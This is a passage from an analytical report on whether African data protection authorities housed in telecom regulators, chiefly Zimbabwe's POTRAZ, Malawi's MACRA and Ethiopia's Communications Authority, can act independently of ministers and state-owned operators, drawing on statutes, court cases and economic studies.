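Madagascar, which also had no authority in Babalola and Sesan's survey, set one up in 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (July & August 2025)* (2025). Lesotho would have had an enforcer sooner if it had named its telecom regulator, but the government that left the commission empty would also have had influence over the regulator.

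### From statutes to conduct

*Strengthening Data Protection in Africa* (Andere and Kathure, 2024), a report by the international digital rights organisation Access Now, examines what data protection authorities have done and concludes that most in Africa "are not substantively independent". It gives no count of these authorities, and bases its conclusion on ministries' control of their budgets and on case studies, two of which concern phone users.

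In 2022 the Communications Authority, Kenya's telecom regulator, ordered phone companies to re-register their customers' SIM cards. The companies also collected facial biometrics, and some continued after the regulator explained that this was unnecessary and went beyond its order. Kenya's data commissioner, whose office is under the same ministry as the Communications Authority, stayed silent. In Ghana, people also had to re-register their SIM cards and provide biometric data, in connection with the national identity card. Ghana's Data Protection Commission was silent too, although the country's Data Protection Act limits data collection to what is necessary.

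Abdulrauf rates Kenya's law a class above Ghana's, but both authorities stayed silent in the disputes over SIM cards. This suggests that better wording makes little difference when the complaint is about another arm of government. Andere and Kathure see a pattern in Kenya, where the commissioner's office has penalised private companies such as the phone maker Oppo but has often fallen short in cases with ties to other state agencies. However, they did not pick these cases at random. The silence on SIM cards is not proof of ministerial pressure either, because an office with few staff might also stay out of a large national dispute.

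The Kenyan case also complicates the argument for a separate authority. The telecom regulator, whose own order had started the problem, was the public body that told the companies they had gone too far. If it had also been the DPA, it would have had the same conflict of interest that Ethiopia's regulator has over its SIM card register. The separate DPA could have judged the order impartially, but it did not do so.

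Some specialists are more positive, including the researcher Grace Mutung'u. At a web forum on the report, which IAPP covered, she argued that DPAs try to be as independent of the executive as they can and "have done pretty well" in implementing the law. Regulators, including those Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson consulted, are well placed to describe pressure that doesn't appear in statutes, but they have reasons to be careful about what they disclose.

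### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies directly compares the independence of telecom-housed and separate authorities. Babalola and Sesan's sheet includes only one telecom regulator, and Raji and colleagues distinguish designated bodies from new ones only to describe who enforces the law. Andere and Kathure's cases on independence come from Kenya and Ghana, which both have separate authorities, and *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (2025) also compares two separate authorities.

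A direct comparison would also face selection bias, because governments that dislike independent oversight may be more likely to give data protection to an agency they already control. Abdulrauf finds it unsurprising that Uganda's Act omits independence, given the country's political system. A low score for such an agency might therefore reflect the government more than the agency's structure, and a separate commission under the same president might do no better. Comparing Uganda with South Africa cannot separate the effect of the government from the effect of the agency's structure.

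Countries that move the role from one body to another offer a better test, because much else stays the same. Nigeria moved data protection from its IT agency to a separate commission under a 2023 Act, but the lawsuit over the commission's funding suggests that separation did not settle how it would be funded. The IT agency was also not a telecom regulator. If Malawi carries out its plan to make the DPA independent of MACRA, researchers will be able to compare how a telecom regulator and a separate authority treat the same ministries and phone companies.

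## Whether the regulator can act against the government that directs it

The law can both protect a regulator's independence and put it under a minister, and surveys of statutes rarely show which provision prevails. Zimbabwe's telecom regulator, POTRAZ, enforces data protection under a 2021 law that frees it from outside direction, but an older telecom law lets a minister give it orders. The government also plans to use AI in welfare and other public services, so POTRAZ may soon have to judge decisions that ministries make with AI.

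### Zimbabwe's two laws

Zimbabwe's *Postal and Telecommunications Act* set up POTRAZ in 2000 and still governs its board, director general and accounts. The *Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2021) made POTRAZ the data protection authority without changing how it is run. Section 6(2) of the 2021 Act frees POTRAZ from "the direction or control of any person or authority" when it lawfully carries out its data protection functions. Abdulrauf counts the Act as having no provision on independence. The Act does not describe POTRAZ as independent, but section 6(2) gives it some protection.

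Other clauses in the two laws give ministers ways around it.

| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| **Cyber and Data Protection Act** | |
| Section 6(1)(d) | POTRAZ takes administrative acts that breach privacy principles to court, "in consultation with" the information minister |
| Sections 11(4) and 28(4) | The minister responsible for the state's cybersecurity and monitoring centre may give directions on sensitive data that affects national security or state interests, and on transfers of personal data abroad |
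| Section 32 | The ICT minister makes regulations "in consultation with" POTRAZ |
| **Postal and Telecommunications Act** | |
| Section 25 | The minister may give the board policy directions in the national interest, and the board must comply |
| Section 26 | The minister, after consulting the President, may order the board to reverse, suspend or rescind a decision |

Suppose the welfare ministry uses software to decide who receives a grant, and the software wrongly rejects a disabled applicant in Gweru. She complains to POTRAZ, which can investigate and ask the ministry for documents. If POTRAZ finds that the ministry broke the law, its most relevant function is section 6(1)(d), which lets it challenge the decision in court. But the information minister, a colleague of the welfare minister, has to be involved in that challenge.

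MISA Zimbabwe argues that the phrase "in consultation with" gives the minister a veto. Zimbabwe's constitution says that a person who must act "after consultation" need not follow the advice, but it leaves "in consultation with" undefined. MISA Zimbabwe infers that the undefined phrase does require following the advice, so POTRAZ could sue only if the minister agreed. The telecom Act supports this inference because it uses both phrases, presumably with different meanings. In the text that ICT Policy Africa publishes, the President appoints the board "after consultation with" the minister, whereas the board appoints the director general "in consultation with" the minister.

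POTRAZ could reply that the phrase comes at the end of section 6(1)(d), after a reference to challenging laws on privacy. It might therefore apply only to those challenges and leave POTRAZ free to contest a ministry's decisions. The veto reading would also help POTRAZ in one respect, because section 32 uses the same phrase and the ICT minister would then need POTRAZ's agreement to make regulations.

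Zimbabwe's government might be able to protect its welfare software without a veto. Section 25 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects, but the right doesn't apply where the decision rests on "a provision established by law". Unlike Malawi's Act, Zimbabwe's doesn't require safeguards in that case. Section 32 lets the minister regulate how people exercise the right. If a court accepted that a regulation counts as a provision established by law, the minister could make the software lawful and leave POTRAZ with nothing to enforce. POTRAZ could prevent this only by withholding its agreement to the regulation.

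### Which clause is likely to prevail

The telecom Act already had a clause, section 4(3), freeing POTRAZ from outside direction. Section 6(2) of the 2021 law repeats it word for word, so the drafters seem to have copied it. Both versions begin "Subject to this Act". In the telecom Act, those words make the clause subject to the minister's powers in sections 25 and 26, so POTRAZ must still obey directions given under those sections.

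In the 2021 law, however, "this Act" means that law itself. The phrase covers the security directions in sections 11(4) and 28(4), but not powers in a different statute. On this reading, section 6(2) overrides sections 25 and 26 of the telecom Act whenever POTRAZ acts as the DPA. Two ordinary rules of interpretation support this. A later law usually prevails over an earlier one that it contradicts, and a specific rule usually prevails over a general one.

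The government could reasonably answer that section 26 covers "any decision or action of the Board", and that the same board runs both jobs. The 2021 law amended the criminal code and the law on interception but left the minister's powers over POTRAZ alone, and judges are reluctant to conclude that parliament removed a power without mentioning it. Veritas' *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2026), a bulletin from a Zimbabwean group that monitors legislation, assumes that section 25 still binds the board and concludes that POTRAZ's real independence "may be open to question".

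If POTRAZ were ordered to reverse a finding against a ministry, it would probably win in court, because section 6(2) forbids exactly that kind of control. A court would be more likely to uphold a policy direction, which does not decide a case. But a direction to concentrate on banks and insurers for two years could keep POTRAZ away from ministries just as effectively.

In practice the minister's powers will probably prevail, because nobody is likely to bring the dispute to court. The board would have to defy the minister to do so, and its members depend on the government, since the President appoints them for terms of up to three years. According to the text of section 29 published by ICT Policy Africa, the minister has to approve the director general's terms of employment, and the board needs the minister's approval to dismiss a director general on all but a few grounds. The telecom Act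 also has a section on proceedings against the authority if it fails to comply with a direction.

In July 2015 the government dismissed the entire POTRAZ board, nine months after appointing it. The ICT minister, Supa Mandiwanzira, cited corruption, abuse of funds and poor governance, according to Munyoro's *Minister dissolves Potraz board over 'rancid corruption'*. Gambanga's *Government fires the telecoms regulator POTRAZ board* (2015) mentions frequent trips and requests to attend training. The dismissal may have been justified, but it showed later boards how quickly they can lose office. President Mnangagwa appointed the current board of eleven in March 2026, and one member represents the ICT ministry, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). Unless that member withdraws, the ministry will be represented when the board discusses a complaint against it.

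Ministers have also overruled POTRAZ. In August 2016 it directed mobile operators to suspend cheap Facebook and WhatsApp bundles, and the ICT minister later reversed the directive. The reversal helped phone users, and it shows why a government might want the power to overrule a regulator that sets prices. That reason is much weaker for a DPA, whose decisions may be about the government itself. Kubatana's *Posts and Telecomms Auth Bill* (2018) reproduces a 2017 draft of a new telecom law, which kept both ministerial powers. In a 2015 case reported by Law Portal, a High Court judge described POTRAZ as regulating "under the watchful eye of" the minister.

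Outsiders might not learn that a minister had intervened. The board must print policy directions in its annual report, along with any views it has expressed on them, but section 26 has no such rule for orders to reverse a decision. The minister must give the board notice and fourteen days to respond in writing, which is fair to the board but does not inform the complainant. The applicant in Gweru could appeal to the Administrative Court under section 34 of the 2021 law and argue that POTRAZ had given in to an unlawful direction, but only if she found out about the direction.

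Veritas also questions whether POTRAZ has power over ministries at all. POTRAZ's guidelines require ministries to be licensed as data controllers. Veritas considers this wrong, because a Zimbabwean statute generally binds the State only if it contains a specific provision doing so, and the Act has no such provision. On that view, the police, the army and the ministries need no licence. The Act's definition of a data controller does include "public bodies", which supports POTRAZ's position, at least for public bodies that are legally separate from the State. But if Veritas is right, and if the argument applies to more than licensing, POTRAZ would lack jurisdiction in the cases where its independence matters most.

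POTRAZ clearly has powers over private organisations, and these also worry Veritas. POTRAZ can demand documents and inspect security measures, so it could examine the membership lists of a human rights group. Veritas objects to the lack of statutory safeguards, but does not accuse POTRAZ of behaving oppressively. A regulator that finds it hard to resist a minister could use such powers against the government's critics.

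### The January 2019 internet shutdown

The government's 2019 internet shutdown is the best-documented case of the state interfering with the networks that POTRAZ regulates, although POTRAZ was not yet the data protection authority. On 12 January the president announced a 150% rise in fuel prices. Protests followed, and on 14 January the government imposed a shutdown that lasted about a week, according to RFK Human Rights' summary of the court case, *Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights and Media Institute of Southern Africa*.

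Zimbabwe's internet shutdown was much more likely ordered by Owen Ncube, the minister of state for national security, than by POTRAZ, because the High Court case was about Ncube's directives and the government admitted them in its court papers. A Veritas bulletin in Kubatana's *The Internet Shutdown* (2019) also traces the order to a warrant from Ncube. Global Voices' *Amid civil unrest, internet shutdowns are making Zimbabwe's economic crisis worse* (2019) instead reports that POTRAZ itself shut the internet down. The mobile operator Econet told customers that it was "obliged to act when directed to do so", as Kubatana reports, and other providers issued similar statements. POTRAZ was a respondent in the case, along with the president, the head of intelligence and three mobile operators, according to Bulawayo24.

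On 16 January, lawyers for three journalists and MISA Zimbabwe demanded that Ncube withdraw the warrant. When he did not reply, they filed an urgent court application the same day. Five days later Justice Owen Tagu ruled that Ncube had no authority to issue directives under the Interception of Communications Act. According to Kubatana's *High Court sets aside internet shut down directives* (2019), the president directly administers that Act and eleven others, and had not assigned it to Ncube. The directives were therefore illegal, and the judge ordered the operators to restore full service.

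The ruling settled who could use the Act but not whether the government may shut down the internet at all, as Techweez's *Zimbabwe High Court orders internet access restoration* (2019) points out. Solomon Kembo, who headed the Internet Society's Zimbabwe chapter, told Global Voices (2019) that the government had lost on a "technicality" and could order another shutdown through the correct office. Veritas made a stronger argument, recorded by NTJWG, that the Act allows the state to intercept and monitor communications, and nobody can intercept messages on a network that is switched off. If the court had accepted this, no minister could have used the Act for a shutdown.

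The main lesson for POTRAZ is that the government could bypass it. *State-Ordered Internet Shutdowns* (Mare, 2020) describes governments sending shutdown orders to operators through either ministers or regulators. In Zimbabwe the security minister issued the order, so the independence clause in the telecom Act was irrelevant. Journalists, civil society groups and a judge provided the protection.

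The 2021 law brought POTRAZ closer to the state's interception system. It established the Cyber Security and Monitoring of Interception of Communications Centre in the Office of the President and made it the only facility for authorised interception. The committee that advises on whether to grant warrants includes a POTRAZ nominee and members from the police, the defence ministry and the Central Intelligence Organisation. The minister can issue a provisional warrant before the committee advises, and withdrawing it later does not affect what officials have already done under it. A subscriber who complained to POTRAZ, as the DPA, about unlawful interception might therefore be asking it to examine a warrant that its own nominee had discussed.

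### The AI strategy and charter

The government's aims for AI respond to real problems. *Zimbabwe eyes AI-driven public services* (Sibanda, 2026) reports that Edgar Moyo, the minister for public service and social welfare, wants AI to reduce administrative delays and bring assistance to vulnerable people on time. Moyo cited a 2025 survey that put citizens' satisfaction with public services at about 65% and identified delays, unequal access to digital platforms and barriers for people with disabilities. Software that processed grant applications faster could help many of the people affected. Using it would also make the welfare ministry responsible for the kind of automated decisions that the Gweru applicant might contest.

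The National AI Strategy for 2026–2030, which President Mnangagwa launched in March 2026, covers much more than welfare. *Implications of Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression* (MISA, 2026) describes plans to use AI in farming, health, mining, finance and public administration, to give Zimbabwe control of its own data and systems, and to base the technology on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of human dignity and shared responsibility. The strategy's eight principles include transparency and non-discrimination. *Zim AI strategy* (Tendai, 2026) lists five flagship projects: a national competition, a regulatory sandbox, an innovation fund, a literacy campaign and a central national data platform.

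The President chairs the National Digital Regulatory Committee, the top body in the structure, and the ICT ministry is its secretariat. MISA Zimbabwe explains that POTRAZ houses the steering committee and a separate implementation office coordinates the work. Bringing the President and POTRAZ together makes some sense, because a president can make ministries cooperate in a way that a regulator cannot, and only POTRAZ has legal power over automated decisions. But POTRAZ would then house the committee that steers the government's AI programme and also rule on complaints about that programme. The European Court of Justice objected to a milder overlap in Austria, where the DPA shared staff with a government department that it supervised.

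This overlap could matter most for the central data platform. Section 9 of the 2021 law requires data controllers to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. A platform that combines health, tax and school records would raise the issue of incompatible reuse. POTRAZ would have to apply section 9 to one of the strategy's main projects, and a finding against the platform would go against a programme the President oversees.

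In November 2026 the cabinet approved a National AI Charter to put the strategy into effect. The charter sets ethical principles and provides for oversight and accountability, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2026). It also includes a complaints process, and the information minister, Zhemu Soda, described its commitments as binding, according to Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*. Soda is also the minister POTRAZ must consult under section 6(1)(d). Every ministry and agency must now appoint an AI liaison officer and draw up an implementation plan, according to Whitehead's *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer* (2026).

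These officers would at least give a POTRAZ investigator someone to ask about a ministry's systems, and the plans could show what each ministry intends to use. But the officers work for the ministries, and a cabinet charter is not legislation. The cabinet can discipline a ministry that ignores the charter, but a rejected applicant would still have to rely on the 2021 law in court.

MISA makes a similar objection to the strategy, which has no direct legal force. It fears that the government will carry out the riskier projects while the ethical safeguards remain aspirations. Its main example is the National Reality Check Platform, an AI system for verifying claims in the media and government communications. The strategy does not specify who would run it or by what criteria. The 2021 law already made spreading "false data messages" a crime in Zimbabwe, and the authorities have used this offence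 against journalists. MISA also points out that the monitoring centre in the President's Office works without judicial oversight.

This criticism concerns plans, and the government is still building its institutions and might yet add the safeguards. ICT minister Tatenda Mavetera defended the existing framework in parliament after a legislator asked how Zimbabwe would comply with a May 2026 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. She cited the constitution's guarantees of free expression and access to information and the law that made POTRAZ the data protection authority, according to NewsDay's *Zim aligns cyber law with African digital rights framework*. Her defence depends on POTRAZ to protect people from misuse of their data, which makes its place in the AI structure more important. Parliament could keep the strategy but move the steering committee to the ICT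 ministry, which is already the secretariat, and leave POTRAZ to supervise from outside.

### Malawi's and Eswatini's independence clauses

Malawi's Data Protection Act gives the country's telecom regulator, MACRA, better protection on paper. Section 4(2) requires MACRA to act "independent of the direction, influence or interference of any person or entity". The clause covers informal pressure as well as orders, and it does not begin with "Subject to this Act". The minister can make regulations, but can name further categories of sensitive data only on MACRA's recommendation. Zimbabwe gives its security minister a larger role, with the power to direct how the rules on sensitive data apply to national security.

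Section 4(2) protects MACRA only in its work under the Data Protection Act. An official who wanted to influence a data protection case could still pressure MACRA through other matters, such as a licensing dispute or the reappointment of its leaders. Jimmy Kainja, a lecturer at the University of Malawi, finds that enforcement is weak and resources are short. His *Surveillance, privacy, and civil society* (2025) adds that broad legal exemptions let state agencies bypass some requirements on grounds of national security.

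Eswatini's independence clause allows broader exceptions. The law that established the Eswatini Communications Commission makes it independent "except as otherwise provided in this Act or any other written law". According to MISA Zimbabwe, one such law is a 1989 law on public enterprises, under which the minister responsible for telecoms appoints the commission. Because the exception covers every other law, parliament can reduce the commission's independence without amending the clause. The commission does better on accountability, since it reports to parliament on both its telecom and its data protection work. In Zimbabwe, the minister receives POTRAZ's report and then lays it before parliament.

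### MACRA's call-monitoring system

MACRA's history shows the limits of an independence clause. More than a decade before it became the DPA, it bought a system called the Consolidated ICT Regulatory Management System. Kainja describes the system as designed for lawful interception, internet monitoring and a registry of handsets, and Malawian newspapers called it the "spy machine". MACRA also asked phone companies for their customers' call records. According to the Global Network Initiative (2025), an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, the request covered who called whom, when, for how long and from where, which text messages people sent and received, and which handsets they used.

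In 2011 Alick Kimu, a mobile phone subscriber, went to court over MACRA's directive that phone companies hand over records. The High Court held that the companies would breach his right to privacy under the constitution, the communications law and their own licences if they complied. It found that the directive could not pass the constitution's test for limiting a right, and that MACRA itself had a duty to safeguard customers' privacy. The companies did not hand over the records.

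Kainja, citing a 2017 article by Juwayeyi on MACRA's formal and actual independence, reports that the court was concerned about the regulator's potential for abuse. The public feared the government more than the regulator. Phone companies won support by stressing privacy when many Malawians distrusted state monitoring under President Bingu wa Mutharika. A regulator that collects such records makes them available to whoever can put pressure on it, so its actual independence would have mattered more than any legal clause. The companies had their own interests, since few firms want their regulator to see all their traffic, but here those interests protected their customers.

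### When the regulator is itself a data controller

The Kimu case also points to a conflict of interest within MACRA, which is a data controller when it collects call records and is now also the DPA. A subscriber who objected to the collection would have to complain to the body running it, as Ethiopians would over their SIM card register. Section 4(2) would not help, because nobody outside MACRA would be interfering. Stronger independence could make this worse by stopping a minister from ordering MACRA to give up a bad project.

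If MACRA asked for call records again today, its position would in some ways be better than in 2011. Section 8 of the Data Protection Act allows a public authority to process personal data where a written law authorises it, or for a task in the public interest. Section 26 allows restrictions on people's rights for a public authority's monitoring, inspection or regulatory work, in addition to the exemptions for security and crime. MACRA itself would first decide whether its project qualified. A subscriber could then ask the High Court to review the decision, but might do better to go straight to the court, as Kimu did. He won on his constitutional right to privacy, which an Act of parliament cannot take away.

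That route depends on people who are willing to sue, and such outside scrutiny is necessary if a DPA cannot be expected to investigate itself. Kainja interviewed seven members of Malawian civil society organisations and found that a lack of technical knowledge and funding, political sensitivity, and a perception that the subject is elitist limited their work on digital rights. These groups put up little resistance when Malawi introduced a national digital identity programme in 2017 and compulsory SIM registration in 2018.

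Zimbabwe's law defines a data controller as anyone POTRAZ can license, including public bodies, so on a literal reading POTRAZ should apply to itself for a licence. Section 33 makes it an offence for POTRAZ staff to violate the Act, with a maximum prison term of two years, compared with seven for a data controller that breaks the rules on sensitive data.

A parliament that keeps the two roles in one agency could send complaints about how the regulator handles personal data to a different body. In Malawi, the Human Rights Commission could investigate them, with the same powers to demand documents that MACRA has over everyone else.

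## Whether state-owned operators are treated more gently

Ethiopia's government appoints the leaders of the Communications Authority and owns Ethio Telecom, the dominant operator that the authority regulates. Ethio Telecom's records show whom its subscribers call and roughly where they are, and its mobile money service, telebirr, records what they pay for. If the company trained a model on these records to decide who may borrow, a customer who was refused a loan would have to complain to the Communications Authority. If the authority upheld the complaint, the state would lose income and perhaps a source of information about its citizens.

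The ministry that makes telecom policy often also manages the state's shares in operators. Jaupart and Begazo (2023), in *Corporate Governance and Transparency of State-Owned and State-Linked Digital Enterprises in Africa*, surveyed 44 companies in 18 countries for the World Bank, including Ethiopia and Eswatini. They could identify who acts as the owner, for instance by choosing board members, at 37 companies. The telecom ministry or its equivalent filled that role at 60% of these, the finance ministry at about a third, and a body at arm's length from the government at only 8%. These figures may overstate the problem, because the researchers chose countries partly for signs of trouble with state companies.

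The paper also describes Seychelles, where the government department that regulates communications owns a third of an undersea cable. Other operators were denied wholesale access to the cable, and the department was slow to remedy this. Ethiopia and Zimbabwe have at least separated the regulator from the operator, so the risk there is government pressure on the regulator.

### What studies of phone prices show

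Economists have looked for favouritism towards state-owned operators in prices. Their studies are the best available evidence on whether ownership changes a telecom regulator's decisions, but they are only indirect evidence about data protection.

The price researchers usually study is the interconnection rate, the fee one operator pays another for completing a call on its network. A new entrant has few customers, so most of its calls end on the old operator's network, and a high fee makes those calls more expensive to provide. A government that owns the old operator therefore has a reason to want a high fee, especially if it plans to sell shares in the company soon.

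Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these rates in the 15 countries then in the EU from 1997 to 2003, using 101 observations. They scored each regulator on 12 formal safeguards, such as fixed terms, a role for parliament in appointments and adequate staff. The index also gives a point to regulators that cover several sectors. Scores ran from 1.5 to 10.25, with an average of about 6.5. The researchers estimated how the rate varied with the state's share in the operator and with the regulator's score, controlling for how urban each country was and for changes over time that affected all the countries.

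In their preferred estimate, the advantage of a fully state-owned operator over a fully private one, in eurocents a minute, is:

2.618 − (0.344 × the regulator's score)

With an average regulator, this comes to 0.38 eurocents, more than a third of the average rate of 1.07 eurocents. One more safeguard would remove nearly all of it. Where the operator was fully private, extra safeguards made no measurable difference, which fits the idea that safeguards work by restraining a government with a financial interest in the operator.

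The formula gives implausible results near the top of the scale. Italy's regulator scored 10.25 in 2003, and at that score the formula predicts that a fully state-owned operator would get a rate 0.9 eurocents lower than a private one, which is more than the average rate that year (0.71 eurocents). The formula is therefore at best a guide to regulators near the middle of the scale.

The study cannot prove that ownership caused the higher rates, because it mostly compares countries with one another. Ownership and safeguards changed too little within each country to separate their effects reliably. Edwards and Waverman also suspected that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger formal rules, which would hide the benefit of those rules. They tried to correct for this by replacing each regulator's score with a prediction based on whether it fell in the bottom, middle or top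 third of the same index. This seems unlikely to solve the problem, because whatever raises a country's score will often move it into a higher third too. Without the correction, the state operator's advantage is 0.46 eurocents and each safeguard removes only 0.20, so a country would need at least two more safeguards to cancel it.

The index also measures only formal independence. Britain scored 5.75, below average, although most industry experts regarded its regulator as the EU's benchmark for independence.

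Other work on Europe supports the finding about ownership more than the finding about safeguards. Edwards and Waverman describe a 2003 study by Bauer that also found higher rates where the state owned the operator, but no sign that independence reduced them. The study had only 15 observations, one for each country in 2000. *Regulation and state ownership*, which covers the EU from 2000 to 2004, found only weak evidence that operators with state shareholders got more favourable interconnection prices.

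Research on poorer countries has mostly examined whether reform improved phone service, rather than how regulators treat state-owned operators. In *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*, Wallsten (1999) tracked changes within each of 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. The sample included Malawi and Côte d'Ivoire but not Ethiopia or Zimbabwe. Countries that sold the state operator without creating a separate regulator had about 1.5 fewer main lines per hundred people than they would otherwise have had. With a separate regulator, the loss was about 0.2. Where the state kept its operator, a separate regulator made no measurable difference to the number of lines.

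In Wallsten's data, a regulator helps after privatisation, while in Edwards and Waverman's, independence matters under state ownership. These findings seem to conflict largely because the studies used different measures. Wallsten recorded only whether a country had a telecom agency that was not directly under a ministry, so an agency that always obeyed the government could still count. Edwards and Waverman compared how well protected the regulators were. Together, the studies suggest that creating an agency does little to restrain a government that still owns the operator, and that stronger legal protection for the agency might do more.

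Wallsten also acknowledges that the variable reflects a country's willingness to reform more than it reflects the regulator, and that poor service may lead to privatisation rather than result from it.

*The Effect of Endogenous Regulation on Telecommunications Expansion and Efficiency* (Gutiérrez, 2003) used a better measure for 22 Latin American countries from 1980 to 1997. Its six elements include the regulator's independence from government, the clarity of its role and whether a law rather than a decree created it. Countries with higher scores expanded their networks more and ran them more efficiently. Because the index combines independence with five other qualities, the result cannot show how much independence contributed.

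The African evidence beyond Wallsten is thinner. Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck (2006), in *Telecommunications Services in Africa*, found that the actual quality of regulation did much to lower prices and improve access, but this finding does not show whether state operators got better treatment.

More recently, Faccio and Zingales (2022) found in *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry* that politically connected operators get rules that restrict competition. A private company whose shareholders are close to the president could therefore receive the same favours as a state company, and a law aimed only at state ownership would not address this.

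### Ethio Telecom and Safaricom Ethiopia

State-owned Ethio Telecom had a monopoly in Ethiopia until the government sold a second licence. A consortium led by Kenya's Safaricom won it in May 2021 and paid $850 million up front, according to IFC (2022), the World Bank Group's private investment arm, which advised the government on the sale. Since then the Communications Authority has had to settle disputes between Ethio Telecom and a competitor that paid the state for its licence.

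The Ethiopian Communications Authority has ruled against Ethio Telecom on points that mattered. In 2022 it mediated the first interconnection agreement between Ethio Telecom and its rival, with rates to be revised after a cost study (TechAfrica News, 2024). The revision cut the fee for completing a mobile call by about a quarter, from 0.31 to 0.23 birr a minute, from 1 May 2024 (Sakwa, 2024, *Ethiopia's ECA Follows Kenya's Lead in Efforts to Make Phone Calls Cheaper*). This helps the smaller network most. The authority's method was still fairly favourable to Ethio Telecom, because it spread the operators' full costs, including overheads, across their services. That usually gives a higher fee than counting only the extra cost of carrying a rival's calls.

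The ruling on infrastructure was harsher. The authority made Ethio Telecom lower the rent it charges Safaricom for infrastructure and accept most of the payment in birr instead of dollars, according to Addis Fortune's *Authority Orders Ethio telecom to Cut Infrastructure Rental Prices for Safaricom*. Ethio Telecom's chief communication officer, Messay Woubishet, acknowledged that the change would make it harder for the company to meet its foreign currency needs. Dollars are also valuable to the Ethiopian state, so the ruling is a good example of the authority imposing a cost on its own government.

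Both companies now publish standard terms for connecting to their networks. The authority approved Safaricom's on 29 October 2025, in its *Approval and Publication of Reference Interconnection Offer (RIO)* (2025), and Ethio Telecom's *Reference Interconnection Offer (RIO)* (2025) followed in November. Pham reports in *Safaricom Ethiopia passes 15m active subscribers* that the company reached 15 million less than four years after launch. That growth would have been difficult if the regulator had consistently tried to protect Ethio Telecom.

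The World Bank is less satisfied. WeeTracker's *Ethio telecom Vs. Safaricom* summarises a World Bank report which found that customers could not send money between telebirr and Safaricom's M-Pesa. The report also recorded accusations that Ethio Telecom had blocked Safaricom's apps on its network and received preferential treatment in handling government payments. It recommended an independent board for Ethio Telecom and called on the Communications Authority to act decisively. The Bank had earlier objected to a government decision to limit investment by independent companies that build and rent out phone towers. According to ITWeb Africa's *World Bank to invest US$200m in Ethiopia's telecommunications*, it argued that this forced new operators to use Ethio Telecom's infrastructure. The Bank has an interest in the matter because IFC, its private-sector arm, helped sell the second licence,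 but its complaints may still be valid.

| Matter | What happened | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for completing calls | The Communications Authority cut them by about a quarter | Mainly Safaricom |
| Infrastructure rent | The Communications Authority lowered it and moved most payments to birr | Safaricom |
| Independent tower companies | The government limited their investment | Ethio Telecom |
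| Transfers between telebirr and M-Pesa | No link when the World Bank reported | Ethio Telecom |
| Government payments by mobile money | The World Bank reported accusations of preferential treatment | Ethio Telecom |

The authority's own rulings favoured Safaricom, while Ethio Telecom gained most from government decisions and from issues that nobody decided. The cases are few, and the authority may not be able to resolve the last two, since the central bank regulates payment companies. But they suggest that a study of rulings alone would miss much of the advantage of state ownership, because a regulator can decide every case fairly and still leave the state company's most valuable privileges in place.

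Ethio Telecom and the government have also grown closer. Parliament has approved Frehiwot Tamiru, the company's former chief executive, as minister of innovation and technology, according to O'Grady's *Ethio Telecom boss accepts ministry appointment*. Frehiwot ran a company with one of the country's largest collections of personal data and now leads the ministry that drafted the data protection law and sets policy on it. A minister with that background would understand the subject unusually well, but would also have to decide whether to tighten rules on practices that began under their own management.

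### NetOne, TelOne and Econet

In Zimbabwe, the same regulator oversees state and private operators. The state owns NetOne, a mobile operator, and TelOne, the fixed-line company, while Econet, the largest mobile operator, is private. In principle this allows a better test than Edwards and Waverman's, because both kinds of company face the same laws, courts and economy.

Differences in how a regulator treats state-owned and private operators are difficult to interpret. In Ethiopia the state owns the dominant operator, so the regulator has to confront the government to do its ordinary job of restraining the dominant company. In Zimbabwe the dominant operator, Econet, is private. If POTRAZ is stricter with Econet than with the state-owned NetOne, it may be favouring the state's company, or it may be restraining the market leader as any competition regulator would.

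Licence fees would be a cleaner comparison, since a company's size does not excuse it from paying. Critics have long complained that POTRAZ let NetOne fall behind on fees that Econet had to pay. The complaint is plausible, because fees paid by state-owned NetOne mostly move public money from one government account to another, whereas Econet, a private company, has to use its own money. But without reliable figures for what NetOne owed and details of the terms POTRAZ gave it, the complaint remains unproven.

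The minister's power to overrule POTRAZ matters more for state operators than for private ones. Econet, a private operator, can sue if it thinks a decision against it is unlawful, but state-owned NetOne would rarely need to, because its owner can ask for the decision to be reversed.

### Whether toughness on prices carries over to data

Supporters of Ethiopia's arrangement can argue that a regulator with a record of disciplining Ethio Telecom is the right body to police the company's use of personal data. Balcha Reba's claim about the authority's experience with operators has some merit, since the authority has made Ethio Telecom hand over cost data and change its prices, and it knows the company better than a new commission would.

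In the price cases, Safaricom had the money, lawyers and technical staff to show the authority exactly what was wrong. A data case would often lack such a complainant. A subscriber rejected by a credit model may not know that a model was involved, and loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

The government also wanted competition. It had sold a licence for $850 million, planned further reform with the World Bank's support, and needed investors to believe that the regulator would treat them fairly. When the authority cut Ethio Telecom's charges, it was carrying out government policy as well as resisting the company. Ordering the deletion of location records that the police find useful would be a much harder test for the authority, because no investor would be asking for it and part of the government might oppose it.

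The argument is strongest where data protection and competition overlap. Endale reported that at the parliamentary hearing in January 2024, Ethio Telecom's representative objected that the bill would let data move freely to others. "We invest a lot to collect data and store it," the representative said, and asked how the company would be compensated. If customers could take their telebirr payment history to M-Pesa, Safaricom could use it to offer them loans. Safaricom would therefore have good reason to press the authority to enforce a right to move data, and the record on prices suggests that the authority might well do so.

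Neither Ethio Telecom nor Safaricom would gain from a rule against scoring borrowers by the people they call, and both would probably oppose it. The authority could then treat the two companies equally but be lenient with both over their use of customer records, and its price rulings would not reveal this.

There seems to be no published case of an African data protection authority housed in a telecom regulator penalising a state operator over personal data. This is weak evidence of leniency, because Ethiopia's authority is still at an early stage of enforcement, POTRAZ has only just begun mandatory inspections, and complaints settled in private would not appear in the public record. Still, no data case yet shows that these authorities will act against state operators.

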